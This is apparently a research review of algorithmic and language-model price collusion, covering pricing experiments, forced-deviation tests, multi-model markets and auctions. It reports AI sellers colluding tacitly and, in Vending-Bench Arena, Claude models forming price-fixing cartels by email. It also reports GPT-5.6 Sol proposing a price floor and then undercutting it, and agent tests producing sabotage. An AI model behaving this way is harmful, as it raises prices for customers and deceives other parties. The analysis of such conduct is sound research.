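DORA, the Diplomacy program, played badly with copies from a different training run. Calvano and colleagues tested pricing programs for the same problem by pairing ones that had trained with different partners. The average index dropped from 0.85 to about 0.2. The programs kept learning but no longer tried random prices, and they recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time. That still took tens of thousands of periods, which a firm would have to go through in a real market.

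Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn (2022), in *Robust Algorithmic Collusion*, trained pricing programs, stopped their learning, and then paired them with new rivals. The programs' profit index was between 0.70 and 0.87 with their training partners, but fell to roughly the competitive level on average with new rivals. When the new rival also had different costs from the old one, the index fell by 72%. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found a similar drop in 2,000 random pairings. Their index, which measures prices instead of profits, fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

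Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs from different pairs that had settled on the same price, and the index fell just as far, so the drop was not simply due to programs aiming for different prices. Two pairs can charge the same price but return to it in different ways after a disturbance. When one program from each pair is matched, neither makes the moves that would trigger the other to raise its price again.

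The trained programs also failed to cooperate when Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired them with a grim-trigger seller, which started at a high price and would have kept it there as long as they didn't undercut it. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had done so, and prices then stayed low. The programs had adapted to one partner's reactions but had not learned that rivals in general might retaliate.

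Eschenbaum and colleagues found one way to keep prices high when pricing programs face new rivals. They gave each program only its own last price as input, so it had less to learn about any particular rival. In markets with higher costs, these programs reached high prices and kept them against rivals they hadn't trained with. This was not tacit collusion in the economic sense, because the programs couldn't detect a rival's price cut and so couldn't punish it. Eschenbaum and colleagues worry that firms could reach such outcomes by agreeing, or just sharing an understanding, about how to design their software.

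### Forcing a seller to cheat in a copied market

The same questions apply to language models, but their strategies are harder to inspect because they aren't stored as a table of 3,375 numbers. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) develops tests that work for both kinds of agent.

In the central test, a *paired deviation test*, the researchers copy a running market, including each seller's history and the random numbers that will influence its later choices. They force one seller in the copy to cut its price for a single period, then let both markets continue. Any later difference between the rival's prices in the two markets should result from the cut.

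Suppose both sellers charge 1.81, and the researchers force one of them down to 1.63 in the copy. If the rival then charges 1.63 in the copy and 1.81 in the original, it has matched the whole cut, and its response is 1. A rival that cared only about its current profit would also lower its price, by 0.29 to 0.44 of the cut. Tran and Yu therefore count a response as punishment only if it is larger than that and makes the cut unprofitable.

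They add three kinds of check:

- **Placebos** are sellers that can't be colluding, such as a program that cares only about the current period. If a placebo charges the same high price, the price doesn't depend on punishment.
- **Scale sweeps** multiply all prices and costs by ten, as if the currency had changed. This makes no difference to an equilibrium, but it exposes fixed rules such as "charge half a unit more than cost".
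- **Positive controls** are sellers known to punish. A language model with instructions to punish cuts responded by 1.72 times the cut, so the test can detect punishment when it exists.

Q-learning programs in Calvano and colleagues' market responded to a forced price cut by lowering their own prices 1.3 times as much, and the cut lost money. This agrees with the original findings. However, the test forced only one-period cuts, so it couldn't have detected the more profitable plans that Lopes de Moraes and De Losso calculated.

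### What language models learned from different rivals

Tran and Yu then trained small language models in the same market, mainly Qwen3-0.6B (0.6 billion parameters). The model played the game in groups of eight sessions, and training made it more likely to repeat choices that earned more than the group's average. Training also credited each choice with profits from later periods, so the model could in principle learn that a price war eventually raises profits.

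Before training, the model charged about 7.4 on average, almost four times the monopoly price, and earned 13% of the competitive profit. What it learned depended heavily on the rival it trained against. Tran and Yu tested each trained model against a copy of itself. In the results below, the prices and responses come from the first run of each kind.

| Rival during training | Price that two copies charge | Response to a 10% cut | Runs with enforced high prices |
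|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself (self-play) | 1.50 | None | None |
| A seller that copies the model's last price | 2.00 | None | 0 of 3 |
| A seller that often cheats | 2.00 | Matches the whole cut | 4 of 9 |

Within 50 rounds of self-play training, the model was charging almost exactly the competitive price of 1.47. But it had only learned to add half a unit to its cost, whatever its rival did. When Tran and Yu multiplied the currency by ten, the model still added half a unit and charged 10.5, though the competitive price was now 14.7. A placebo that optimized only for the current period learned the same rule.

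**The copying rival** repeated whatever price the model had charged in the previous period. Because the rival matched any price cut one period later, cutting hurt the model, and it learned to keep its price high. Two copies of the trained model charged 2.00, slightly above the monopoly price, and earned 1.50 times the competitive profit. However, neither copy punished price cuts, and a seller that cut its price by 10% gained 0.39 of a period's competitive profit. The model had not learned to punish cuts because its training rival never cut its price first.

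The cheating rival undercut the monopoly price by 10–25% in about half of all periods. A severe price war would have stopped the undercutting for ten periods, but the model never learned to start one and instead learned to match each cut. When two copies of the model met, they charged 2.00 and earned 1.49 times the competitive profit, almost the same as the models trained with the copying rival. But this time a 10% cut cost the seller that made it 0.18 of a period's competitive profit, because its rival matched the cut and prices stayed low for several periods.

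An investigator who saw only prices and profits could not have told these last two pairs apart. In one pair, a seller slightly more willing to experiment could have profited by undercutting the high price, while in the other, undercutting would have left the seller worse off.

Enforcement was weak even where it existed. Price cuts of up to 5% were still profitable, while cuts of 20% lost money. Seven of the nine runs with the cheating rival produced copies that kept prices high, and the other two produced copies that undercut each other into a price war. Only four of the seven high-price pairs made a 10% cut unprofitable, two of them narrowly. With only nine runs, the true rate of enforcement could be anywhere from 14% to 79%. Three of nine pairs based on somewhat larger Qwen models or on Llama also enforced high prices.

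### Why the models never learned the price war

The price war would have earned the model more than matching, by about one period's competitive profit if it started early enough. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model tries, and in each run it tried the war between 5 and 23 times in roughly 40,000 responses to a cheat. Matching was much easier to find by chance, because the prompt gave the rival's last price but not the low price that the war required.

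Tran and Yu tested this explanation by replacing one response in ten with a price war and training the model as if it had chosen the war. The model learned to fight price wars in all four runs. But in three of them, two copies of the model fought these wars only in situations like those where the researchers had forced one, and a 10% cut from their usual price of 2.00 was still profitable.

Q-learning programs, which try every price, discovered the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but they had 30 times as much experience as the language models. With the same amount of experience as the language models, they discovered it in only 1 in 50 runs.

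These results can be reconciled with the argument that Q-learning programs keep prices high because they explore too little, since both too little exploration and a lot of it can keep prices high. A seller that experiments only a little may miss a profitable price cut and leave its price high by mistake. Learning to punish a rival takes far more experimentation, because the seller has to try an expensive response often enough to see that it changes what the rival does.

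### Does self-play breed collusion?

The pricing experiments give little evidence that self-play teaches sellers to collude, although it produced the strongest poker and Stratego programs. The language models that trained with copies of themselves didn't learn to keep prices high or to punish. Arslan and colleagues also trained a small language model without its Q-learning table, and it didn't reach a collusive outcome either.

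Tran and Yu suggest the reason is that a copy never cheats systematically, so nothing in self-play connects a seller's profit to how it treats a cheat. DORA had a similar gap because it had never played against anyone who held a grudge. The language models learned to match price cuts only when their training included a rival that repeatedly cut prices. A firm might train its agent against such a rival just to prepare it for a tough market, without intending to collude. If competing firms then used the same model, its copies might together keep prices high.

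Q-learning programs reach high prices by training with each other, which is close to self-play, although each keeps its own table. But they need hundreds of thousands of periods with the same partner, and most of what they learn is useless against a new one. Calvano and colleagues contrast this with AlphaGo, which mastered the board game Go partly by playing itself. They argue that almost everything a program learns by practicing a zero-sum board game carries over to a real match. Sellers in a pricing game have to coordinate, though, and different pairs may learn different ways to do it.

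The results for language models have large caveats. Tran and Yu's models had at most 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the models a firm would probably use, and trained for about 100,000 periods, always with a single rival. A larger model might try a price war more often, which would give training something to reinforce. Size alone may not be enough, since even untrained models with 32 billion parameters tried a price war in at most 1.5% of their responses to a cheat. But GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, matched a 10% price cut in full with no training in the game. If a model already responds to cuts before training, self-play might strengthen that response rather than have to discover it, but nobody has tested this yet.

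## Do language-model sellers keep prices high, and does it matter who their rivals are?

A firm can let a large language model set its prices without training it first. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning programs. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level. Q-learning programs typically need hundreds of thousands of periods to reach such prices.

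Each period, a seller received both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written one period earlier. It needed the notes because the model otherwise retains nothing between periods. It wasn't told how demand depended on price or that its competitor was an AI. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation or retaliation.

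The researchers compared two versions of the prompt, with 21 runs each. In the cautious version, they warned the seller against actions that undermine profit. In the aggressive version, they encouraged it to experiment with risky prices and noted that undercutting a competitor usually means selling more.

With the aggressive prompt, sellers charged 1.69 on average, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.93. Their profits correspond to a collusion index of about 0.55. With the cautious prompt, prices were higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits were close to the monopoly level.

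The aggressive prompt gave the sellers no new information. When Fish and colleagues asked sellers with the cautious prompt whether undercutting usually increases sales, all 20 answers were yes. A firm could therefore, without realising it, pick a wording that raises prices. Asking the model first might not help, since GPT-4's reply to the researchers was that it would not help them collude.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The cautious prompt again led to higher prices, but the model colluded much less than GPT-4. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the cautious prompt and 29% with the aggressive one.

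Instructions can also push prices too low. When Keppo and colleagues told two GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion, the sellers charged about 1.04, barely above their cost of 1. By the demand formula, each seller earns only about a tenth of the competitive profit at that price.

### Do sellers hold back to avoid a price war?

Fish and colleagues looked for an explanation in the sellers' notes. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Such sentences were more common with the cautious prompt.

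To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers rewound the runs to an early period, replaced a seller's notes with a sentence about either avoiding price wars or undercutting, and let the seller choose a price again. Sentences about avoiding price wars raised prices by 0.039 on average, while those about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. The notes therefore do influence prices, but the effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices.

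It is less clear that a price cut would have started a price war. With the cautious prompt, a seller charged about 1 cent less when its rival had charged 10 cents less in the previous period. Even if the rival's price stayed 10 cents lower, these estimates imply that the seller would lower its own price by only about 2 cents in total. Tran and Yu calculated that a seller that cares only about its current profit would lower its price by 3 to 4 cents.

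These estimates come from ordinary price movements. A large, sudden cut might provoke a stronger reaction, like GPT-5.2's in Tran and Yu's forced-cheating test. But Fish and colleagues' price data don't show that GPT-4 punished its rival. GPT-4 may have kept its price high to avoid a price war that its rival would not have started.

### Markets with several models

Competing firms will often use different models. Lee tested this case in the four-seller market described at the start, where the price is 1.33 under competition and 2.05 under a monopoly. The sellers used the cheapest model from each provider: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. All of them ran with minimum reasoning and a shortened version of the cautious prompt.

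Lee compared 11 combinations, each with 20 runs of 200 periods. The table shows averages for the last 50 periods. The last column gives the index expected if each model did as well in a mixed market as in a market of its own.

| Sellers | Average price | Collusion index | Index expected from single-model markets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | |
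| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Two Gemini, two GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 |
| Two GPT, two DeepSeek | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 |

In GPT's own market, prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of the 20 runs, so high that most customers bought nothing. GPT's negative score there therefore doesn't mean that it competed hard.

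Gemini made a similar mistake in four runs, where all the sellers got stuck at their opening price of 3.00 and earned 0.034 each per period. By the demand formula, a seller that cut its price to 1.80 would have earned about 0.54, or 16 times as much. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, though it was bad for both them and their customers.

Mixing models made little difference on average. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But markets with Gemini tended to do better than expected, while those with Claude but not Gemini tended to do worse.

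Lee traces this to the opening prices. Every Gemini seller started at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 periods, after which Gemini and Claude almost stopped changing theirs, so markets that started higher tended to stay higher. GPT kept changing its prices, so prices settled in only 11 of the 100 runs that included it, compared with 102 of the 120 without it.

Gemini kept prices up but earned the least of the three models that colluded. When it shared a market with DeepSeek, Gemini charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek charged 1.79. The six-cent difference won DeepSeek enough customers to give it an index of 0.87, compared with 0.59 for Gemini. Across the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned the most, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT.

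Economists call this *price leadership*, where one firm holds a high price and the others win customers by charging slightly less. Fish and colleagues saw something similar when they gave one seller the cautious prompt and the other the aggressive one. The aggressive seller charged less and earned more. A firm in Gemini's position might eventually change its model or instructions, and the high prices could then collapse.

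Gemini and Claude did little to discourage undercutting. After period 30, Gemini lowered its price in response to only 22% of new undercuts, and Claude to 18%. Some of these undercuts were probably too small to matter, but the low rates suggest that inertia kept prices high more than punishment of undercutting did.

DeepSeek mentioned price wars most often in its notes but colluded least of the three models. The phrase appeared in 53% of periods for DeepSeek, compared with 26% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. Fish and colleagues argue that fear of a price war keeps GPT-4's prices up, but that explanation may not hold for other models.

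Lee's results for particular mixtures are uncertain. No two-model market differed statistically significantly from its expected score after correction for the number of comparisons. The index for Gemini with GPT was 0.05 in the first ten runs and 0.65 in the ten collected the next day. The low score with one seller of each model is more reliable because both batches gave similar results.

### Sellers with different goals or information

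Keppo and colleagues varied the sellers' goals and information instead. Their sellers mostly used a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, in the same two-seller market that Fish and colleagues used. The prompts gave patient sellers a discount factor of 0.95 and impatient sellers a discount factor of 0, so that only current profit counted for the impatient ones. In another condition, one of two patient sellers could not see its rival's past prices.

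Each result below is an average over ten runs. The last column is a rough conversion that applies the demand formula to the average price.

| Sellers | Average price | Lift above 1.47 | Approximate collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patient | 1.80 | 22% | 0.91 |
| One patient, one impatient | 1.62 | 10% | 0.49 |
| Two patient, one without price data | 1.58 | 7% | 0.36 |
| Two patient, one with a smaller model | 1.78 | 21% | 0.87 |
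| Two impatient | 1.47 | 0% | 0 |

Differences between sellers in patience and data cut the price increase by more than half, which fits the theory of tacit collusion. The sellers still kept between a third and a half of the possible gain.

Fish and colleagues found no such effect when they added a statement to the aggressive prompt that earlier profit is preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.69 with or without it. The statement was much milder than telling a seller to ignore the future. It also made the sellers write about price wars 1.7 times as often, perhaps because any mention of the future made them think about it more.

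Keppo and colleagues also report that the lift drops to 11% with four sellers and 3% with five. But they measure it from 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. The same demand formula gives a competitive price of 1.33 for four sellers and 1.31 for five, which makes the lifts about 23% and 15%. Three sellers charged 2.00, the monopoly price for a market of three. The published figures may therefore overstate how much extra competitors help customers, though sellers did take much longer to coordinate when there were more of them.

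Both research teams agree that mixing models doesn't necessarily lower prices. In Keppo and colleagues' study, a larger and a smaller model colluded almost as well as two large ones, and Lee's Gemini and Claude sellers did better together than either did alone. But Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when sellers differ, while Lee finds no general effect of mixing models.

Differences in what each team changed explain much of this conflict. Keppo and colleagues took away one seller's reason to cooperate or its ability to monitor its rival. Lee's sellers all had the same goal and saw the same prices. A seller's instructions and data may therefore matter more than which company made its model, although mixing models can also bring prices close to the competitive level, as it did in Lee's market with one seller of each model.

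The teams' results also differ on who gains from price leadership. In the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model led the way to high prices, then settled at 1.75 while the smaller one charged 1.80. By the demand formula, the leader earned about 15% more than its follower, the opposite of what happened to Gemini, because a leader earns less than its follower only if its price stays higher.

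Keppo and colleagues ended each run once the sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, so they could have missed later undercutting. Lee let every run continue for 200 periods.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested language-model sellers of identical products, where the cheaper seller gets every customer. Sellers that chose a new price each period after seeing the full price history kept prices high. Those that received summaries of their own profits and chose a mix of prices for the next 25 periods moved towards the competitive price.

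Bichler and colleagues also paired a seller that had the full history with one that got summaries and couldn't see its rival's prices. The seller with the full history often set a high price, and the other learned to stay just below it. From time to time, the first seller lowered its price to win some sales, then raised it again. Prices can therefore stay high on average without ever settling.

### When both sellers get the same advice

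Two firms that use the same language model may receive similar advice even if they never communicate. Cao and Hu (2026) study this in *LLM Collusion* with a mathematical model of two sellers. The language model has some tendency to recommend high prices, which changes as the provider retrains it. The language model's *output fidelity* is how closely its recommendations follow that tendency.

A simplified calculation shows why similar advice matters. Suppose each seller in the two-seller market is advised to charge either 1.93 or 1.47. Each earns 0.338 if both charge the high price and 0.223 if both charge the low one. If their advice differs, the seller charging 1.47 earns about 0.37 and the other about 0.12.

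If a is the chance that both sellers get the same advice, high-price advice earns more on average when

0.338a + 0.12(1 − a) > 0.223a + 0.37(1 − a),

or when a is above about 0.69. If the two sellers' advice matches more often than that, the records will show that high-price advice made more money, even though either seller could have gained by ignoring it. Retraining on those records could then strengthen the tendency.

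Cao and Hu's full model also has a fidelity threshold, below which competition is the only long-run outcome. Above it, the market can end up either competitive or collusive, depending on the language model's initial tendency. With perfect fidelity, the market always ends in full collusion unless the language model started out recommending only low prices. Firms may want consistent advice because it makes a system more reliable, but in Cao and Hu's model that consistency can lead to collusion.

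Retraining less often, on larger batches of data, makes a tendency to collude more likely to last. Small batches contain more random variation, which can move the market back towards competition.

This mechanism differs from tacit collusion in a repeated game because it works through the provider's retraining instead of a threat between sellers. Fish and colleagues' experiments don't test it, because GPT-4 was not trained on the sellers' queries. The mechanism would require a provider to learn from its customers' pricing results, and enough competing firms to follow the same model's advice.

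Firms could also end up with similar instructions. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) gave two GPT-5.2 sellers a shared set of instructions. After each round of simulated markets, another language model read the results and rewrote the instructions to increase profits. Tian told the model rewriting the instructions to give only general advice, with no specific prices.

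After three rounds, the instructions advised sellers to keep a steady discount relative to their competitors, avoid identical prices and stop experimenting once they had found a good range. Prices became more stable, and each seller's profit moved closer to its share of the monopoly profit (p = 0.03). The instructions also worked in markets that had not been used to optimise them. Total profit did not change significantly, so the main effect was steadier collusion with a more even split. Rival firms that each optimised their own prompts might get different results, because here both sellers shared every improvement.

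### Dividing the market

Sellers can also avoid competition by specialising in different products. Lee summarises a 2024 experiment by Lin, Ojha and colleagues in which two language-model firms competed in a *Cournot* market, where firms choose how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Both firms could make the same two products, but each had lower costs for a different one. Without communicating, each withdrew from the product that its rival made more cheaply.

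This behaviour is ambiguous, because competing firms would also concentrate on what they make cheaply, which saves resources. It harms customers when a firm gives up profitable sales and leaves its rival free to charge more.

*Institutional AI* (2026), by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, compared GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash in the same kind of market, where firms choose quantities instead of prices. According to Lee, pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. This supports Lee's finding that mixing models has little effect on average.

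### Sellers that can write to each other

In the experiments above, the sellers could communicate only through their prices or quantities. In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, sellers can also send emails, trade goods and transfer money. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and tries to end with as much money as possible.

Some models have colluded explicitly, using email to form cartels. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 did so in an early contest. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose fixing prices in a later contest against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of Andon Labs' other business simulations.

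Such agreements can be short-lived. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol competed against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, and all three were buying drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately dropped its own price to $2.14. This reduced its margin from 65 cents to 64 and made it the cheapest seller. According to TechFeed, Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with $7,000 and Kimi K3 with $3,200.

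Email makes it easier to agree on a price, but as with the Diplomacy programs' deals, it doesn't make anyone keep the agreement.

Anthropic has also studied groups of agents that interact in markets and other shared settings. Its *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that some institutions will consist only of agents, because agents will outcompete people on speed or cost. Knudsen (2026), in *Testet KI-agenter «samarbeidsevner»*, reported that the company's tests led to both price cooperation and sabotage.

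### Do more capable models collude more?

A model needs some skill to find a profitable price. Before their main experiment, Fish and colleagues had five models set prices in a market with no competitor. Only GPT-4 reliably found the best price, and Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two of its three runs. Models that fail this test would be unlikely to sustain collusion, but more capable models don't always collude more.

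In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-5.2, using the cautious prompt and a high level of reasoning. The average price was 1.79, and the average profit corresponds to a collusion index of about 0.43. With the same prompt, GPT-4 had earned close to the monopoly profit. The stronger model therefore colluded less, but it still charged far more than the competitive price.

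A higher price does not by itself show more skilful collusion. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two patient copies of GPT-5-mini charged 2.31, which is 57% above the competitive price but also well above the monopoly price. By the demand formula, each seller earns only 0.24 at that price, barely more than the competitive 0.22. When one of the two was impatient, the average price fell to 2.00, which would earn them about 0.33 each. Making the sellers differ in patience lowered prices but probably raised profits, because the two patient copies had been charging too much.

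The Arena results show no steady trend either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 formed fewer cartels than its predecessors and also made less money. Fable 5 then returned to fixing prices. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports a claim by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics".

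Greater skill can help a model propose a cartel and persuade others to join, but it can also help the model see when cheating would be profitable, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. How developers train a model to treat rules and promises may matter as much as its general ability, and this training can change from one version to the next.

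## Does hidden information make collusion harder in auctions and trading?

Most of the pricing agents described so far could see exactly what their rivals charged. In many markets, competitors don't have this information. Bidders in a sealed auction don't see each other's bids, manufacturers give large customers private discounts, and traders on an exchange see prices move without knowing who is buying.

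The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that this kind of secrecy makes collusion fragile. A seller that loses customers can't tell whether a rival has secretly cut its price or people want less of the product. If sellers can't detect cheating, the threat of punishment won't deter it.

In 1984 Edward Green and Robert Porter showed that collusion can survive even when firms can't see what their rivals do. In their theory, firms watch something public, such as the market price, and all compete hard for a while whenever it looks bad enough. Some of these price wars break out when nobody has cheated, but the firms have to fight them because cheating would go unpunished if they forgave every bad result.

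Lee's four-seller market shows how much difference the quality of the signal makes. Suppose the sellers can't see each other's prices, but each period they all get a signal that is either good or bad. A bad signal appears with probability q if everyone keeps to the monopoly price and r if someone cheats, and it makes them all compete from then on. Cheating then doesn't pay if

δ ≥ G ÷ [(1 − q) × G + (r − q) × L],

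where G is the extra profit from cheating once (0.154) and L is what each seller loses per period when collusion ends (0.12).

| Chance of a bad signal if all are honest (q) | Chance if one cheats (r) | Required discount factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.56 |
| 10% | 50% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 50% | Above 1, so impossible |

The first row is the original case, in which everyone sees every price. In the second, sellers must be more patient to collude, and collusion lasts only ten periods on average even if none of them cheats. In the third, a bad signal is such weak evidence of cheating that no amount of patience can sustain collusion. A shorter price war would let high prices return, but it would also deter cheating less.

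### Bids that carry messages

Bidders in an auction don't know what the others are willing to pay, which also makes it harder for a cartel to decide who should win what. But bidders may settle this through their bids. *What Really Matters in Auction Design* (Klemperer, 2002) describes how two phone companies did so in 1999, when Germany sold ten blocks of radio spectrum. Prices rose in rounds, everyone could see the highest bids, and each new bid on a block had to beat the old one by at least 10%.

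In a spectrum auction, Mannesmann opened with bids of 18.18 million marks per megahertz on blocks 1–5 and 20 million on blocks 6–10. Its only serious rival, T-Mobil, noticed that 18.18 plus 10% is almost exactly 20. It took this as an offer to split the spectrum, bid 20 million on blocks 1–5 and did not bid on the others. The auction ended after two rounds, with each company holding half the blocks at the same low price. A T-Mobil manager said there had been no agreement.

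The companies did not need to know each other's valuations. With two serious bidders and ten blocks, an even split was an obvious proposal, and either company could have punished a breach at once by bidding on the other's half.

In a US spectrum auction in 1996–97, U.S. West used its bids to punish a rival, McLeod, for competing for lot 378, a licence in Rochester, Minnesota. Most bids were in whole thousands of dollars, but U.S. West bid $313,378 and $62,378 for two Iowa licences that McLeod had been about to win. McLeod understood that the last three digits referred to lot 378 and gave up on Rochester. McLeod then outbid U.S. West in Iowa, so the punishment cost U.S. West nothing.

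Bids in Liar's Poker also carry information, but bidders have good reason to make them hard to read. In the three-digit game that Solly plays, a random hand contains one 2 on average. If a player bids on 2s only when holding at least two of them, the bid raises everyone's estimate of that player's 2s from 1 to 2.1. If half of these bids are bluffs from weaker hands, the estimate rises only to 1.4. Bids are even harder to read because a player can bid again after a challenge. As Dewey and colleagues explain, a player can bid on 2s to see how others react, then switch to another digit, which suggests that the first bid was a bluff.

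Mannesmann wanted T-Mobil to understand its bid because both companies could gain at an outsider's expense, which players of Liar's Poker cannot do. A program that learned to disguise its bids in Liar's Poker would have no practice making an offer that a rival could recognise and accept.

Making bids secret does not always prevent threats, either. Klemperer's example is an auction where every winner pays the lowest winning bid. Suppose two buyers want to split 100 units evenly. Each secretly bids $10 a unit for its first 49 units and $1 for its fiftieth. Both then pay $1 a unit. If one tries to take 60 units, it has to outbid some of the other's $10 bids, and the price for both jumps to at least $10 a unit. The high bids punish cheating automatically and cost nothing if both buyers keep to the split. According to Klemperer, the UK's electricity regulator believed in 1999 that companies in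 the wholesale market were colluding in much this way.

### Learning programs in a sealed auction

In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) tested whether simple programs would learn to bid low without any such scheme. Two Q-learning programs competed in a million auctions for an item worth 1 to each. They could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. After each auction, each program saw only its own payoff. Its only record of earlier auctions was its estimate of each bid's value, so it could not learn to punish a rival.

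The winner pays its own bid in a *first-price auction* and the highest losing bid in a *second-price auction*. Competitive bidders would bid 0.95 in the second-price auction and 0.90 or 0.95 in the first-price one, so the choice of format should hardly matter.

Across 1,000 runs, the seller's average revenue was 0.95 in second-price auctions but only 0.24 in first-price auctions. The first-price result is about 0.79 on a collusion index where 0 is the bidders' profit when both bid 0.95 and 1 is their profit when both bid 0.05.

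The table shows why, for a program whose rival is bidding 0.30. If both bid the same, each wins half the time.

| Program's bid | Average profit, first-price | Average profit, second-price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Suppose that both programs have been bidding 0.30 and one happens to try 0.60, as in an example by Banchio and Skrzypacz. The higher bidder earns more in both first-price and second-price auctions, and its rival, which now wins nothing, starts trying other bids. In a second-price auction, the winner gains nothing by lowering its bid, because it would still pay 0.30. The two bids can match again only if the loser raises its own. In a first-price auction, the winner earns most by bidding just above its rival, so it gradually lowers its bid and the two tend to match at a lower level.

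Old estimates also lead the programs back to lower bids. Suppose both are bidding 0.40, and each earns 0.30 on average. A program updates its estimate only for the bid it makes, so its estimate for a bid of 0.30 may still be high from when both were bidding that amount. Once their estimates for 0.40 fall below it, both return to 0.30. Bids therefore keep moving among several low levels without settling at the lowest one.

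Banchio and Skrzypacz tested three other explanations. The second-price auction is simpler, since one bid is best whatever the rival does, but auctions without such a bid also became competitive when the winner paid a mixture of the two bids, mostly the losing one. Restricting the programs' experiments to neighbouring bids made little difference, so they weren't just failing to find the profitable ones. Second-price bidders that started low returned to 0.95 if they explored enough. When the researchers added an artificial pull towards lower bids, second-price auctions also ended below the competitive level, which supports their own explanation.

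The remedy was to tell bidders the winning bid. A program that learns it has lost to a bid of 0.40 can work out that 0.30 would have earned nothing and 0.45 would have earned 0.55. It then updates its estimates for every bid, so an outdated estimate no longer favours 0.30, and bids rise to the competitive level. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when it switched its display-ad auctions to the first-price format. Asker and colleagues' pricing programs also learned from prices they hadn't charged, and became competitive in the same way. Regret-minimising bidders typically need this kind of feedback to learn at all.

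This reverses Stigler's argument. Revealing bids helps a cartel that relies on punishment, because it exposes members who cheat, but it hurts bidders who bid low because they don't know what a higher bid would have earned. A seller that publishes the winning bid may therefore make simple learning programs compete while making it easier for companies like Mannesmann to collude.

### Search advertising

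Search engines sell several ad positions at once, and the top one gets the most clicks. In a *generalised second-price auction*, which Google and Bing use, each advertiser pays the next-highest bid for every click. In a *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction*, each advertiser pays for the value that those below it lose because it is there, so it can't gain by bidding anything other than what a click is worth to it.

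*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Bidding and Collusion in Online Advertising* (Decarolis, Rovigatti and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of competitive bidding. Five advertisers value a click at $5, $4, $3, $2 and $1, and four positions get 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. In the standard benchmark for the generalised second-price auction, the last four advertisers bid $3.15, $2.30, $1.60 and $1, and the search engine earns $96. Most of these bids are well below what a click is worth to the advertiser, even without collusion, so an investigator can't identify collusion just by comparing bids with valuations.

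In simulations with up to five bidders, learning programs tended to bid below the competitive benchmarks in both formats, even though bidding less than a click is worth can never help an advertiser in a single VCG auction. The second-price format that worked well in Banchio and Skrzypacz's study may therefore be less reliable with several positions, unequal bidders and programs that remember past auctions.

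Decarolis and colleagues also found that better-informed programs gave the search engine less revenue. Some of these programs started with better estimates of what each bid would earn, and others knew the auction rules and could calculate the profit from bids they hadn't made. Together with memory, this information may have helped them find profitable low bids. It is different from knowing the winning bid, so the finding doesn't necessarily contradict the benefit of revealing that bid. The results are preliminary, and low bids alone don't show whether other programs would have punished a higher one.

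The search engine's revenue fell further when several advertisers bid through the same agency. An agency that sees its clients' valuations and chooses their bids doesn't have to detect cheating among them, so hidden information does little to protect the search engine from this kind of collusion.

### Language models in a double auction

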